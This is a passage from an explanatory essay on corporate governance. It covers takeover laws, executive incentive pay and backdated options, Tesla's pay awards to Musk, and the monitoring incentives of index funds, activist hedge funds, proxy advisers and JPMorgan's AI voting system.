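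Baker then questioned the statistical method. States passed their laws in different years, and the usual calculation treats companies that already have a law as part of the comparison group for those that get one later. Suppose a law lowers profits by another point each year for several years, and state A passes it in 1986 and state B in 1988. In 1988, profits fall by a point at companies in both states, so comparing them shows no effect. Other patterns can produce an apparent effect where there is none. Baker repeated Karpoff and Wittry's tests on seven outcomes, including profitability, investment and debt, using methods that avoid this error. He found little evidence that the laws had a consistent effect.

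The quiet-life results are therefore weak support for the claim that takeovers disciplined managers, but the failure to find an effect is not much evidence against it either. If the pill had already protected every company, those with and without a state law were equally safe from bidders, and comparing them could not show how that safety affected managers. Hostile bidding reached a record in 1986, the year after Delaware approved the pill, which counts against the strong version of the legal argument. Boards could not yet be sure how far the courts would let them go, and bidders still took over some targets.

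### Takeovers and buyouts today

Hostile bids never returned to the level of the 1980s. Managers contested between 20 and 40 per cent of tender offers in that decade, and 15 per cent or fewer in the 1990s. By 2013 about 5 per cent of American deals were hostile. Friendly mergers, by contrast, recovered quickly from a slump around 1990. Takeover defences probably explain part of the change, since they give bidders reason to negotiate with the board. Managers had also become more willing to sell or break up their companies, partly because stock options now paid them when the share price rose. Where this explains the decline, fewer hostile bids need not mean that managers are less attentive to shareholders, but the pressure on managers to serve shareholders then depends on how boards design executives' pay.

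Buyouts continued under the name private equity. Jensen predicted in 1989 that companies run this way would largely replace those with publicly traded shares. They have not, although Ma and Shleifer put the value of buyout deals at $350 billion in 2019. A buyout disciplines managers by ending the separation of ownership and control at the company it buys. The scattered shareholders sell at a premium to a few investors, who then hold a majority of the votes. Much of those investors' money belongs to pension funds and other clients, who have delegated its management to the investors and must monitor them in turn.

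## Incentive pay

Courts and takeover bidders threaten managers who neglect shareholders, while boards use incentive pay to try to make managers want what shareholders want, usually by paying them partly in shares. The directors have to decide what to reward and how strongly, and they often negotiate those terms with the manager they are trying to motivate.

### What pay should depend on

Shareholders see a company's results but little of what the manager did to produce them. Because results also depend on luck, a manager paid by results bears risk and will want extra pay for it. A flat salary removes that risk but also much of the reason to work hard. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best compromise between limiting the manager's risk and preserving the incentive to work.

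He gives a simple version in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The manager either works hard or slacks. A given result has probability *p* if the manager works hard and *q* if the manager slacks, and the best pay *s* for that result satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*) = λ + μ(1 − *q*/*p*),

where *u*′ is the value the manager puts on one more dollar, and λ and μ are positive constants. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, so the left side rises with pay. Suppose high profits have a 60 per cent chance if the manager works hard and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. Then *q*/*p* is 0.5 for high profits and 1.75 for low ones, and the manager earns more than the flat wage in good years and less in bad ones. The formula treats profits as evidence of effort, although shareholders who offer this contract already know that the manager will choose to work hard.

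Shareholders can improve a manager's contract by using any information that reveals something new about what the manager did, even if it is imprecise, such as rivals' profits. If an oil company's profits and its rivals' profits all rise by 20 per cent, the cause is probably the oil price. But Holmström warns against completely removing the oil price's effect on executives' pay, because executives should consider the price when they decide how much to invest.

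How strong the incentive should be depends on how noisy the measure is. In a standard version of the model, the manager's best share of measured output is

α = 1/(1 + *r*σ²*k*),

where *r* is the manager's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *k* is how fast the burden of extra effort grows. If *r*σ²*k* is 1, the manager should get half of each extra dollar. If the variance is four times as large, the share falls to a fifth.

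These formulas assume that the manager has only one task. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Paying teachers for test scores may raise scores, but teachers may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When tasks compete for the same time and nobody can measure an essential one, the best contract may be a fixed wage, if people will do some work without a bonus. Christiano's scenario has a similar mechanism, with trial and error in place of the bonus.

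The bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers, measured their results daily and kept raising the targets. Some managers responded by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. According to figures in Holmström's lecture, these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned, and the chief executive eventually resigned.

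The share price seems to avoid this problem, since investors care about a company's reputation and safety as well as this year's sales. But investors can only take account of what they know, and a manager paid in shares has a reason to influence what they know.

### How much executives had at stake

In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. They counted pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal, and found that shareholdings mattered most. In *CEO Incentives*, published the same year, they reported that chief executives' total pay varied no more than that of ordinary employees. They suspected that political pressure kept boards from rewarding success more generously.

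At that rate, an executive who wasted $100 million of shareholders' money would lose $325,000. The chief executive in Ma and Shleifer's example would lose $5 million, a tenth of his fortune. An executive with the smaller stake would also lose a tenth of his fortune if all of it were in the company, but he would still approve the project if the prestige were worth more than $325,000 to him. The example is therefore reassuring mainly because it assumes a stake about fifteen times as large as Jensen and Murphy's estimate implies. It also generously assumes that the chief executive's whole fortune is in the company's shares. A study of Swedish companies found that chief executives held 45 per cent of their wealth in their company's shares on average, which would reduce the loss from 10 to 4.5 per cent of the executive's wealth.

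Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman replied to Jensen and Murphy in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* (1998). They found that executives stood to gain or lose millions from ordinary changes in the value of their companies, because even a tiny fraction of a huge company is worth a lot. Stock options had also strengthened the link between pay and company value since 1986, when Jensen and Murphy's data ended.

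In *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research, Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) show that both sides can be right. In 2014 the median chief executive of an S&P 500 company had the equivalent of 0.34 per cent of its shares, worth $67 million. A reorganisation that raised the company's value by 1 per cent would earn that executive $670,000, while spending $1 million of company money on perks would cost the executive only $3,400. Shareholdings of this size encourage executives to improve the whole business but hardly discourage them from taking perks. Edmans and colleagues suggest that direct monitoring is a better way to control perks.

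### From salary to shares

Until the 1950s, large American companies paid their top executives mainly in salaries and annual bonuses. A tax reform in 1950 made stock options more attractive, but they remained a small part of pay until the late 1970s. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the share price rises from $50 to $70, an option to buy at $50 is worth at least $20. If the price falls to $30, the holder does not buy.

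Options grew from 19 per cent of chief executives' pay at S&P 500 companies in 1992 to 49 per cent in 2000. Jensen and Murphy had wanted them to replace other pay, but median salaries stayed at about $1.2 million in 2014 dollars and bonuses rose. Median total pay rose from $3.1 million in 1992 to $10 million in 2001, and was about the same in 2014. In the 1980s, by contrast, average salaries and bonuses at leading companies were still slightly below their 1930s level after inflation, according to *CEO Pay . . . and how to fix it* (Jensen, Murphy and Wruck, 2005).

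Options were popular partly because they looked cheap. A company paid no cash when it granted them, and until the accounting rules changed in 2004 it usually did not have to deduct their cost from its reported profits. By 2014 options had fallen to 16 per cent of pay, while restricted stock had risen to 44 per cent, from 7 per cent in 2000. Restricted stock consists of shares that executives receive in full only if they stay for a set period or, increasingly, if the company meets certain targets. By 2012 about 70 per cent of the 750 largest companies used such targets for some of their share or option awards, up from 20 per cent in 1998.

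### Power or scarce talent

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue that executives largely set the terms of their own pay. Directors depend on the chief executive's goodwill, and the limit on pay is the outrage it would cause among shareholders and the public. Executives therefore prefer forms of pay that outsiders cannot easily see or value, such as pensions, perks and consulting contracts after retirement. On this view, the agency problem that incentive pay is meant to correct also influences how boards design it.

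Edmans and colleagues describe much evidence for this. In 2000 Chase Manhattan paid its chief executive a $20 million bonus for three weeks spent negotiating the takeover of J.P. Morgan, and Chase's share price later fell by a third. Home Depot had tied its chief executive's long-term pay to share returns, but switched to earnings after the share price fell sharply. When companies first disclosed that their chief executives used company aircraft for private trips, their share prices fell by an average of 1.1 per cent.

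Xavier Gabaix, one of the survey's authors, has a different explanation, which he developed with Augustin Landier in 2008. Companies compete for a few very able executives, and the largest companies bid the most because a small difference in ability matters more to them. An executive who can raise a company's value by 0.1 per cent more than the next candidate is worth an extra $1 million to a billion-dollar company and an extra $100 million to one worth $100 billion. In their model, pay is proportional to

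*S*^(1/3) × *R*^(2/3),

where *S* is the size of the executive's own company and *R* is the size of a typical large company. If one company doubles in size, its chief executive's pay rises by about 26 per cent. If all companies double in size, pay doubles everywhere, even though no executive has become more able or more powerful.

Gabaix and Landier's model fits the decades after 1980, when companies and pay both grew enormously, much better than the period from the 1940s to the mid-1970s, when large companies grew but pay hardly changed. Bebchuk and Fried's theory also fits the timing poorly, because pay rose fastest in the 1990s, after boards had been adding independent directors for decades. Gabaix and Landier's model suggests that the two explanations can work together, because a few companies that overpay can force well-run competitors to match them.

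*Performance for pay?* reports that the tenth of companies that paid their chief executives the most, after adjustment for industry and size, had returns about 9 per cent lower than expected over the next three years. Paying the market price for talent would not easily explain such poor returns. But unjustified optimism about a company could raise both its share price and its chief executive's pay, and returns would then suffer when investors corrected their mistake.

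Executive pay is a small cost to shareholders. In 2014, the median S&P 500 chief executive's pay equalled 0.03 per cent of the value of the median company. Edmans and colleagues point out that badly designed incentives can cost shareholders far more if they lead an executive to make one bad acquisition.

### Luck and backdated options

Boards that followed Holmström's advice would try not to reward executives for luck. In 2001, Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether executives' pay rose when their companies did better because of outside events, such as changes in oil prices, exchange rates or industry-wide performance. It did in all three cases, and the effect was stronger at companies without an outside shareholder who owned at least 5 per cent.

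Options and shares make executives' wealth especially dependent on luck. The median S&P 500 chief executive's holdings were worth $97 million in 2000, $38 million in 2008 and $67 million in 2014, and most of these changes came from movements in the overall stock market. Pay that depends on luck is a good sign of managerial power only if it rises more with good luck than it falls with bad luck, because executives would rather have the same average pay without the risk. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn found that pattern in 2006. But executives don't escape bad luck entirely, because boards dismiss more chief executives after bad years for the industry or the market.

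Boards may have good reason not to remove luck from pay. Options that pay only if the company beats its rivals are less likely to pay anything, so the company must grant more of them to provide the same incentive. In one set of calculations, adjusting every option for market movements would raise the cost of pay by 50 per cent on average, and three-quarters of companies would do best to adjust none. Pay that rewards luck is therefore weak evidence of managerial power on its own.

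The evidence on backdated options is much stronger. David Yermack noticed in 1997 that share prices tended to rise just after companies granted options to their chief executives. He suspected that boards were granting them shortly before good news. Erik Lie showed in 2005 that the market as a whole also tended to rise after the reported grant dates. Executives might foresee their own company's news, but they could hardly predict the whole market so often. More likely, companies had looked back over recent prices and picked a date when the price was low.

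Suppose a board grants an executive a million options when the share price is $50, but dates the grant three weeks earlier, when the price was $40. The executive can buy at $40 and has gained $10 million even though the company has not improved. The false date also hides a cost from shareholders and can illegally reduce the company's taxes. Randall Heron and Erik Lie estimated that about 30 per cent of companies had manipulated grants between 1996 and 2005. The practice was more common where independent directors were a minority, but independent directors also received suspiciously well-timed options. The pattern of well-timed grants became much weaker after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made companies report grants within two days.

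### When shares are overvalued

Jensen had spent much of his career arguing that managers should own more of their companies. After the internet bubble of the late 1990s, he concluded that large holdings of shares and options could make things worse when investors overvalued a company.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 but trade at $150, and its chief executive has a million options to buy at $100. The executive could make $50 million by keeping investors optimistic until he or she can sell, but nothing by telling them the truth. The company can't produce results good enough to justify the price, so the executive may turn to dubious accounting or buy other companies to give an impression of growth. Jensen and colleagues compare overvalued shares to heroin, because the early effects are pleasant and the later ones destructive. Ordinary shareholders who sell before the price falls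 also benefit, and the losses fall on those who buy late or keep their shares.

Takeovers do not help when shares are overvalued, because no bidder has a reason to pay $150 for shares worth $100. Jensen and colleagues concluded that only boards and other internal checks could deal with the problem, and that few had been strong enough. Enron's directors took reassurance from the rising share price, which also enriched the executives who were misleading them.

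Holmström thinks it was clearly unsound to let executives sell their shares so quickly in the 1990s. In a model by Edmans and colleagues, executives should keep some of their shares after they retire, long enough for the effects of any manipulation to appear. But longer holding periods also make executives' wealth depend more on luck, and may make them avoid risky projects that would benefit shareholders.

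### Tesla's awards to Elon Musk

In 2018 Tesla's board gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, an award made up entirely of options. The award had twelve instalments, each for 1 per cent of the company's shares, and each depended on Tesla reaching ambitious targets for its market value and operations (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*). Of the shareholders unconnected with Musk who voted, most approved the award. Tesla had met all the targets by early 2023.

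Richard Tornetta, who held nine Tesla shares when the company made the award, sued. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that Musk was Tesla's controlling shareholder and had failed to prove that the award was fair (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*). The court cancelled the options, by then worth about $56 billion. Shareholders voted for the award again later that year, but the court did not change its decision.

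Musk already owned about a fifth of Tesla in 2018, so even without the option award he stood to gain about $10 billion from every $50 billion added to its value. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the award. If his existing stake was enough to keep him working hard at Tesla, the options were a huge agency rent, but if he would otherwise have spent his time on his other companies, shareholders may have made an excellent bargain.

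On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award, holding that cancelling the options was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. *Delaware Supreme Court reinstates Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla CEO pay package* values the options by then at about $139 billion. The court awarded Tornetta $1 in damages and cut his lawyers' fee, which the lower court had set at $345 million. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that the judges decided the case on the narrowest ground and did not rule on whether the award was fair. They acknowledged disagreeing about Musk's liability.

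Tesla had meanwhile offered Musk an interim award worth $29 billion. In *Elon Musk's $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court*, O'Kane (2025) expected Tesla to revoke this award after the ruling. In November 2025 shareholders had also approved a much larger plan, worth up to about $1 trillion if Tesla reaches a market value of $8.5 trillion and meets operating targets.

Paying a manager in shares also gives the manager votes. Someone who owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and receives 12 new ones goes from 20 per cent of the votes to nearly 29 per cent. Ma and Shleifer cite evidence that companies tend to perform better when their managers own more of the shares, except at very high levels of ownership, where nobody can challenge the managers and performance seems to decline. A large enough award can therefore bring a manager's interests closer to the shareholders' while making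 the manager harder to dismiss.

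## Institutional investors as monitors

Managers are easier to challenge when a company's shareholders are few and large. American shareholders are much better placed to challenge managers now than when Berle and Means wrote, because most shares now belong to institutional investors, which are funds that invest other people's money.

### From households to funds

In 1950 institutional investors held about 6 per cent of American shares, and households held most of the rest. Gilson and Gordon (2013), in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism*, report that the institutions' share rose to 28 per cent in 1980 and 51 per cent in 2009, when they also held 73 per cent of the shares in the thousand largest companies. By 2024 asset managers (firms that invest money for others) held 65 per cent of American listed shares, according to *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (Harvard Law School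 Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). The 2024 figure uses a different measure, so it isn't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

Pensions explain much of the change. After the Second World War the United States relied mainly on private pension funds instead of expanding Social Security, and a 1974 law made employers set aside money for the pensions they had promised. Pension fund assets grew from $871 billion in 1980 to $3 trillion in 1990. Many German employers, by contrast, promised pensions without setting up a fund that could buy shares.

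Financial economists had meanwhile persuaded investors to spread their money over many companies. An index fund does this by holding shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. The fund companies BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, dominate the business. They rank among the five largest shareholders in 90 per cent of S&P 500 companies, according to *How Institutional Investors Have Changed Governance Mechanisms Around The World* (Giné, 2025).

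The Big Three together hold about 15 to 16 per cent of the S&P 500, but *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) points out that they have more influence than this suggests. About 71 per cent of individual shareholders do not vote, compared with 9 per cent of institutions. If individuals own 30 per cent of a company and institutions own 70 per cent, shareholders cast only about 72 per cent of possible votes, so a 16 per cent holding supplies 22 per cent of the votes cast.

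Large holdings seemed to solve the problem of rational apathy. An investor with one ten-thousandth of a company would gain only $100 from exposing $1 million of waste, but an institution with 5 per cent would gain $50,000. Challengers also had fewer people to persuade. In 2009 the 25 largest institutions held between 17 and 44 per cent of each of the ten largest American companies without a controlling shareholder. Rockefeller had to write to thousands of Standard Oil's owners, but according to Gilson and Gordon, people representing effective control of many large companies could now "fit around a boardroom table".

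Cheffins shows that this prospect has often disappointed people. In 1959 Galbraith called institutional shareholding the one threat to managers' autonomy, but Berle wrote in the same year that institutions sold their shares when they seriously disliked a company's management. A 1979 study of senior executives found none who said that institutions tried to influence them. Hopes rose again in the early 1990s, when hostile takeovers had declined and regulators made it easier for institutions to talk to one another about a company. By 1998 even the most active institutions were spending less than 0.005 per cent of their assets on monitoring companies. Evidence from Britain suggests that concentrated shareholding alone was not enough. In the 1990s the 25 largest institutions typically held a majority of a British company's shares, but they were still reluctant to intervene.

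### Why funds vote but rarely propose

The funds are also agents of the people who invest in them. A worker whose pension is in a mutual fund depends on the fund company to watch the managers of hundreds of businesses, and cannot vote the fund's shares or choose its holdings. Gilson and Gordon call this agency capitalism. It adds an agency cost between savers and their fund company to the one between shareholders and managers.

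Savers choose funds largely by comparing returns. If an analyst at a mutual fund discovers that a company is badly run, the fund can sell its shares before other investors notice and avoid a loss that its rivals will suffer. If it spends money on improving the company instead, rivals that own the shares gain as much without paying anything. In Gilson and Gordon's example, a fund has 3 per cent of its money in a company and owns 5 per cent of that company. Raising the share price by 10 per cent improves the fund's return by only 0.3 percentage points before costs, and other shareholders get 95 per cent of the benefit. Robert Pozen, then a senior executive at the fund company Fidelity, said that if Fidelity owned a badly managed company, the fund's portfolio manager had made a mistake by buying the shares.

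Public pension funds do not have to compete for customers, because workers cannot easily take their money out. But the funds' trustees compare returns when they choose portfolio managers, so these managers have the same reason to sell shares instead of intervening.

Gilson and Gordon call the funds "rationally reticent", meaning that they will vote on other people's proposals but seldom make their own. From 2007 to 2009 mutual funds made only 84 shareholder proposals, or 4.5 per cent of the total, and 17 of those concerned governance or performance. But they were willing to vote against managers. In 2004 and 2005 they supported proposals to end staggered boards 90 per cent of the time, and proposals to give shareholders a vote on poison pills almost 80 per cent of the time. The small investors of the 1920s who signed the managers' proxy cards had not opposed managers in this way.

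### What an index fund earns from a better company

Index funds cannot sell their shares in a badly run company while it remains in the index, so they might seem to have more reason to improve it. John Bogle, who founded Vanguard, once called them "the best hope for corporate governance", according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*. He had expected them to speak up forcefully, but by 2012 he was complaining that they barely spoke up at all.

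*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) attributes the fact that index funds rarely challenge corporate managers to the difference between what a fund's investors gain and what the fund company gains. The company earns a small annual percentage of the money it manages. If its monitoring makes a holding more valuable, the investors get the increase and the company collects a slightly larger fee.

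If a business is worth $20 billion and each of the Big Three owns 5 per cent of it, about their average holding, each stake is worth $1 billion. A 0.1 per cent increase in the value of the business would be worth $20 million to its shareholders in total, including $1 million to each fund company's investors. The table shows what each fund company would earn from that increase at recent fees. The figures use Bebchuk and Hirst's assumptions that the extra fee continues forever and that a dollar a year from now is worth 10 per cent less than a dollar today, so an extra dollar in fees every year is worth about ten dollars today.

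| Fund company | Average fee | Extra income a year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0.07% | $700 | $7,000 |
| State Street | 0.10% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| BlackRock (its iShares funds) | 0.16% | $1,600 | $16,000 |

The first two fees are for 2025 and come from the *2026 US Fund Fee Study* (Evens and McCann, 2026). The iShares fee is for 2024 and comes from *Fund Fees at Record Lows but Decline Is Slowing*.

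If the improvement took $50,000 of staff time, each fund company's investors would gain twenty times that amount, but none of the three companies would recover its cost. In general, a fund company that keeps a fraction θ of its investors' gain will stop spending when the last dollar it spends earns them 1/θ dollars. For Vanguard, θ is 0.7 per cent, so it would stop when another dollar of work would still earn its investors $143. The investors would want it to keep spending until another dollar earned them only one dollar.

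Competition doesn't help, because every fund that tracks the same index gets the same improvement. It has also made the problem worse by reducing fees. State Street's average fee was 0.16 per cent in 2020, according to Funds Society's *Vanguard and Charles Schwab Crowned with the Lowest Fund Fees*, so an improvement worth $10,000 to it now would have been worth $16,000 then. Lower fees benefit savers directly, but they also reduce what savers pay for someone to monitor their companies.

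The figures depend on Bebchuk and Hirst's assumptions. If the extra value grew by 5 per cent a year along with the rest of the market, the amounts in the last column would double. Vanguard's funds own the company, which appears to keep its fees low enough to make no profit. Bebchuk and Hirst suggest that its leaders want to expand the business, but we cannot infer from this how much they would spend on monitoring. Neither point eliminates the gap of more than a hundredfold, though a sense of duty might narrow it.

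### The case for index funds

Defenders of index funds emphasize the funds' size. Patrick Jahnke argues that the Big Three manage so much money that monitoring costs them little compared with their profits. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock find that even low fees give them better incentives to vote well than most other shareholders have. The table supports both points. If Vanguard had a $1 billion stake in each of 500 companies and could improve all of them by 0.1 per cent, it would earn an extra $3.5 million in fees. That would pay for several people to write and apply a general rule, such as voting against staggered boards.

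Bebchuk and Hirst accept that these incentives can be significant, but they reject the defenders' standard of comparison, because a shareholder can do more than other shareholders and still do far less than its own investors would want. Their figures also explain which work gets done, since applying a general rule costs little per company, whereas judging one company's strategy requires people who know its business. They found that the Big Three concentrated on departures from governance principles, paid limited attention to poor financial performance and spoke privately with only a small minority of their companies.

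Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon also defend index funds, arguing that they compete with funds that pick shares and can attract money from them by making the whole index perform better. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that a fund that had picked the improved companies would gain more from the improvement than the index fund would.

Fund companies may also have reasons to side with managers even when voting against them adds no expense. Many sell services to the businesses whose shares they hold. Research that Gilson and Gordon cite suggests that the more a mutual fund company depends on corporate clients, the less likely it is to support shareholders' governance proposals. A large fund company may also fear a political backlash if it uses its votes aggressively.

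The legal scholar John Coates worries about such power in itself. His "problem of twelve" is the prospect that about twelve people could gain practical power over most large American companies. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated in 2019 that the Big Three cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies and might cast 40 per cent within two decades. If the three voted together with 40 per cent, they would need just over one in six of the remaining votes for a majority. Coates's worry is compatible with Bebchuk and Hirst's, since a fund company can decide an election without spending much on finding out who deserves to win. The votes once dispersed among many shareholders would then be concentrated, but agents whom savers do not elect would cast them.

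### Activist hedge funds

If institutions vote on proposals but don't make their own, other investors can profit by making them. Activist hedge funds, private investment funds that buy shares to change how a company is run, have done this since the early 2000s. Coffee and Palia (2015) note that these funds, unlike index funds, hold large stakes in a few companies.

A campaign begins when a hedge fund identifies a company that it thinks would be worth more under a different strategy and buys shares before announcing its interest. An investor who passes 5 per cent must disclose the stake, which at the time of Gilson and Gordon's article meant filing a report within ten days. The fund then asks the board to make changes, such as selling a division or paying out spare cash. If the board refuses, the fund can nominate its own directors and ask the institutions to vote for them. The fund has to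 persuade the investors who hold most of the votes, but unlike a takeover bidder, it does not have to buy control.

The fund's incentives are much stronger than Vanguard's. Suppose each owns 5 per cent of the $20 billion company, and a campaign makes the company 10 per cent more valuable. Both stakes rise by $100 million. Hedge fund managers commonly keep about a fifth of the profits, so they would receive $20 million, while Vanguard would receive $700,000 in extra fees. Gilson and Gordon therefore think activists make institutions' votes more valuable by investigating companies at their own expense and leaving the institutions to judge the result. They opposed shortening the disclosure period because it would give activists less time to buy shares at the old price.

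Investors usually welcome activists. In a 2008 study, Alon Brav and colleagues found that targets' shares returned about 7 per cent more than expected around the announcement of a campaign. The long-run evidence is more disputed. Bebchuk, Brav and Wei Jiang found in 2015 that targets' operating performance improved over the following five years and that the initial gains in share prices did not reverse. But activists choose companies that are doing badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure reported in 2019 that the long-run gains came mainly from the smallest targets. When they weighted companies by value, they found no reliable gain. Ownership and control are separated mainly in very large companies, so the average gain across all targets is weak evidence of how well activism corrects the problem.

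Coffee also doubts that activism is as democratic as Gilson and Gordon suggest. In *The Agency Costs of Activism* (Coffee, 2017), he observes that few campaigns reach a vote. Most end in a private settlement, partly because chief executives who might lose their jobs would rather negotiate than fight. The activist sometimes receives benefits that other shareholders do not. Coffee also argues that activists often have a short-term agenda that index investors oppose, so an organised minority can get its way against a silent majority. One group of shareholders then gains at the expense of another, even though the managers have responded to shareholder pressure.

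Activists cannot count on the index funds' support. At companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, Vanguard voted for only 8.6 per cent of activists' board nominees in 2025, State Street for 11 per cent and BlackRock for 14 per cent, according to *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025). Only one campaign won the support of all three. These figures exaggerate the activists' weakness if boards settled the strongest cases before a vote. But a board's willingness to settle depends on how it expects institutions to vote, so consistently low support would eventually weaken activists in private negotiations too.

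### New rules and falling support

In 2025 American regulators made it riskier for large institutions to press managers for changes. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a company can file a short disclosure form if it is not trying to influence control, and must otherwise file a longer one. In 2017 the Big Three had 1,118 holdings above 5 per cent in S&P 500 companies. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff said that an investor could lose the short form by pressuring managers, for example by threatening to vote against directors unless the company made a particular change. BlackRock and Vanguard suspended meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. Bebchuk and Hirst had already listed fear of losing the short form as a reason for index funds to defer to managers.

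Before leaving a shareholder proposal off the ballot, companies had usually asked the Commission's staff to confirm that they could. In November 2025 the staff also announced that it would not give a substantive answer to most of these requests during the coming season. Companies could then decide for themselves, although the shareholder might still sue.

Support for environmental and social proposals was falling before that announcement. It averaged 18.8 per cent in 2023 and 11.6 per cent in 2025, while support for governance proposals stayed at around 30 per cent, according to the forum's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Morningstar (2026) found that the Big Three supported only 7.5 per cent of all shareholder proposals in 2025. For the 2026 season, all three removed references to board diversity from their voting policies and reduced what they expected companies to disclose about sustainability,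 according to Weil's *The Big Three & ESG*.

An institution can monitor managers and still vote with them. A fund may oppose an environmental proposal because it would cost savers money, and most directors give shareholders no reason to object. But institutions differ widely in how often they oppose directors. *Divergent Mandates* (2026) reports that State Street opposed 10.7 per cent of directors in 2025, while Vanguard and JPMorgan opposed fewer than 5 per cent. Since these institutions own shares in many of the same companies, some of the gap must come from their own policies.

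Savers could avoid depending on such policies if fund companies passed the votes on to them. BlackRock has led a move to let some clients decide how to vote, which National Review welcomed in 2023 as a step in the right direction. But this brings back rational apathy, and makes it stronger than it is for people who own shares directly. Someone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund has an average of $20 in each company, and would gain 2 cents from making one of them 0.1 per cent more valuable. Fund companies can reduce the effort by letting clients choose a general voting policy once, but clients can't use a general policy to judge whether a particular chief executive should go.

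### Proxy advisers and AI

Institutions have long saved effort by buying recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that advise shareholders how to vote on company ballots. The leading firms are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. American institutions face 250,000 resolutions a year, by one count that Cheffins cites, and they seldom depart from the advice. Researchers disagree about how much the advice influences their votes, because advisers and investors may reach the same view independently. One study that Gilson and Gordon cite found that a negative ISS recommendation cut a director's votes by about 21 per cent on average, while another estimated an effect of 6 to 13 per cent at the median company.

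Proxy advisers add another agent between savers and managers, and only about half of the jurisdictions covered by the OECD (2026) have rules for them. Business leaders have complained for years that proxy advisers have too much influence. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to increase their oversight of these firms and to investigate possible breaches of competition and consumer law (Fenwick, *AI is Coming for Proxy Advisory Firms*, 2026).

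In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, announced that it would stop using proxy advisers for American votes and replace them with Proxy IQ, an internal AI system. In a memo quoted by Banking Dive, the bank said the business was the first major investment firm to end all reliance on outside advisers for these votes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. People are therefore still involved, but with that many meetings they are unlikely to re-examine every recommendation.

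AI could remove one of the obstacles that Bebchuk and Hirst identified. Vanguard will not pay for a thorough study of a company if the study costs $20,000 in analysts' time and brings in only $7,000 in fees, but it will pay if an AI system can do the work for $200. Institutions might then examine individual companies as closely as activists do, and might even make proposals of their own.

Cheaper research would not change a fund company's incentives. JPMorgan is also a bank that sells services to many of the companies whose directors it votes on, and it sets the instructions for its internal system, Proxy IQ. When the bank used an outside adviser, clients could at least compare its votes with the adviser's recommendations. If clients cannot see what the internal system recommended, they will find it hard to tell whether a vote for a company's managers reflects the evidence, the bank's instructions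 or a portfolio manager's decision to overrule the system.

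## How much was corrected, and for whom

Managers of large American companies now face independent directors, takeover bidders and institutional investors with enough votes to replace a board. Adam Smith expected company managers to be negligent and wasteful, but Ma and Shleifer observe that people who entrusted their money to corporate managers have usually got it back, "often with a handsome return". However, the American economy also did extraordinarily well in the two decades after the Second World War, when proxy fights were rare and boards tended to side with managers. Good returns therefore show that agency costs were bearable, but not that these checks reduced them.

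Measuring the correction would require comparing agency costs before and after it, but economists have no good measure of those costs for the 1950s. Their best estimates come from later decades and cover the costs that remained.

### The agency cost that remains

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3 per cent if boards lost their reluctance to dismiss chief executives and nothing else changed. Boards would then dismiss 13 per cent of chief executives a year instead of 2 per cent, he told Knowledge at Wharton. Profitability would rise by only 0.5 per cent, because bad executives would still do damage before boards found them out, and each dismissal would cost money.

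Taylor used chief executives' departures between 1970 and 2006 to estimate that boards acted as if a dismissal cost about $1.3 billion, well above his minimum of $200 million. Severance pay, the search for a successor and disruption accounted for about $300 million. He attributes the remaining $1 billion to entrenchment, which includes directors' friendship with the chief executive and their dislike of the upheaval. But entrenchment in this model is simply the remainder after subtracting the other costs. If some official retirements were really dismissals, boards were less reluctant to dismiss chief executives than the model implies.

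Taylor found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500. Ownership is usually most dispersed in companies of that size, so this is good evidence against the idea that their managers cannot be removed. He suggests that directors of famous companies worry more about their reputations. Entrenchment was also lower after 1990 than before, which is one of the few direct signs of improvement over time.

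Shareholders may even want some entrenchment. Taylor points out that a friendly board may help attract a talented executive who would refuse a riskier job. Boards can also dismiss the wrong people, since they sometimes blame executives for bad luck. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014) found that limiting shareholders' power over the board can improve its decisions about whom to dismiss.

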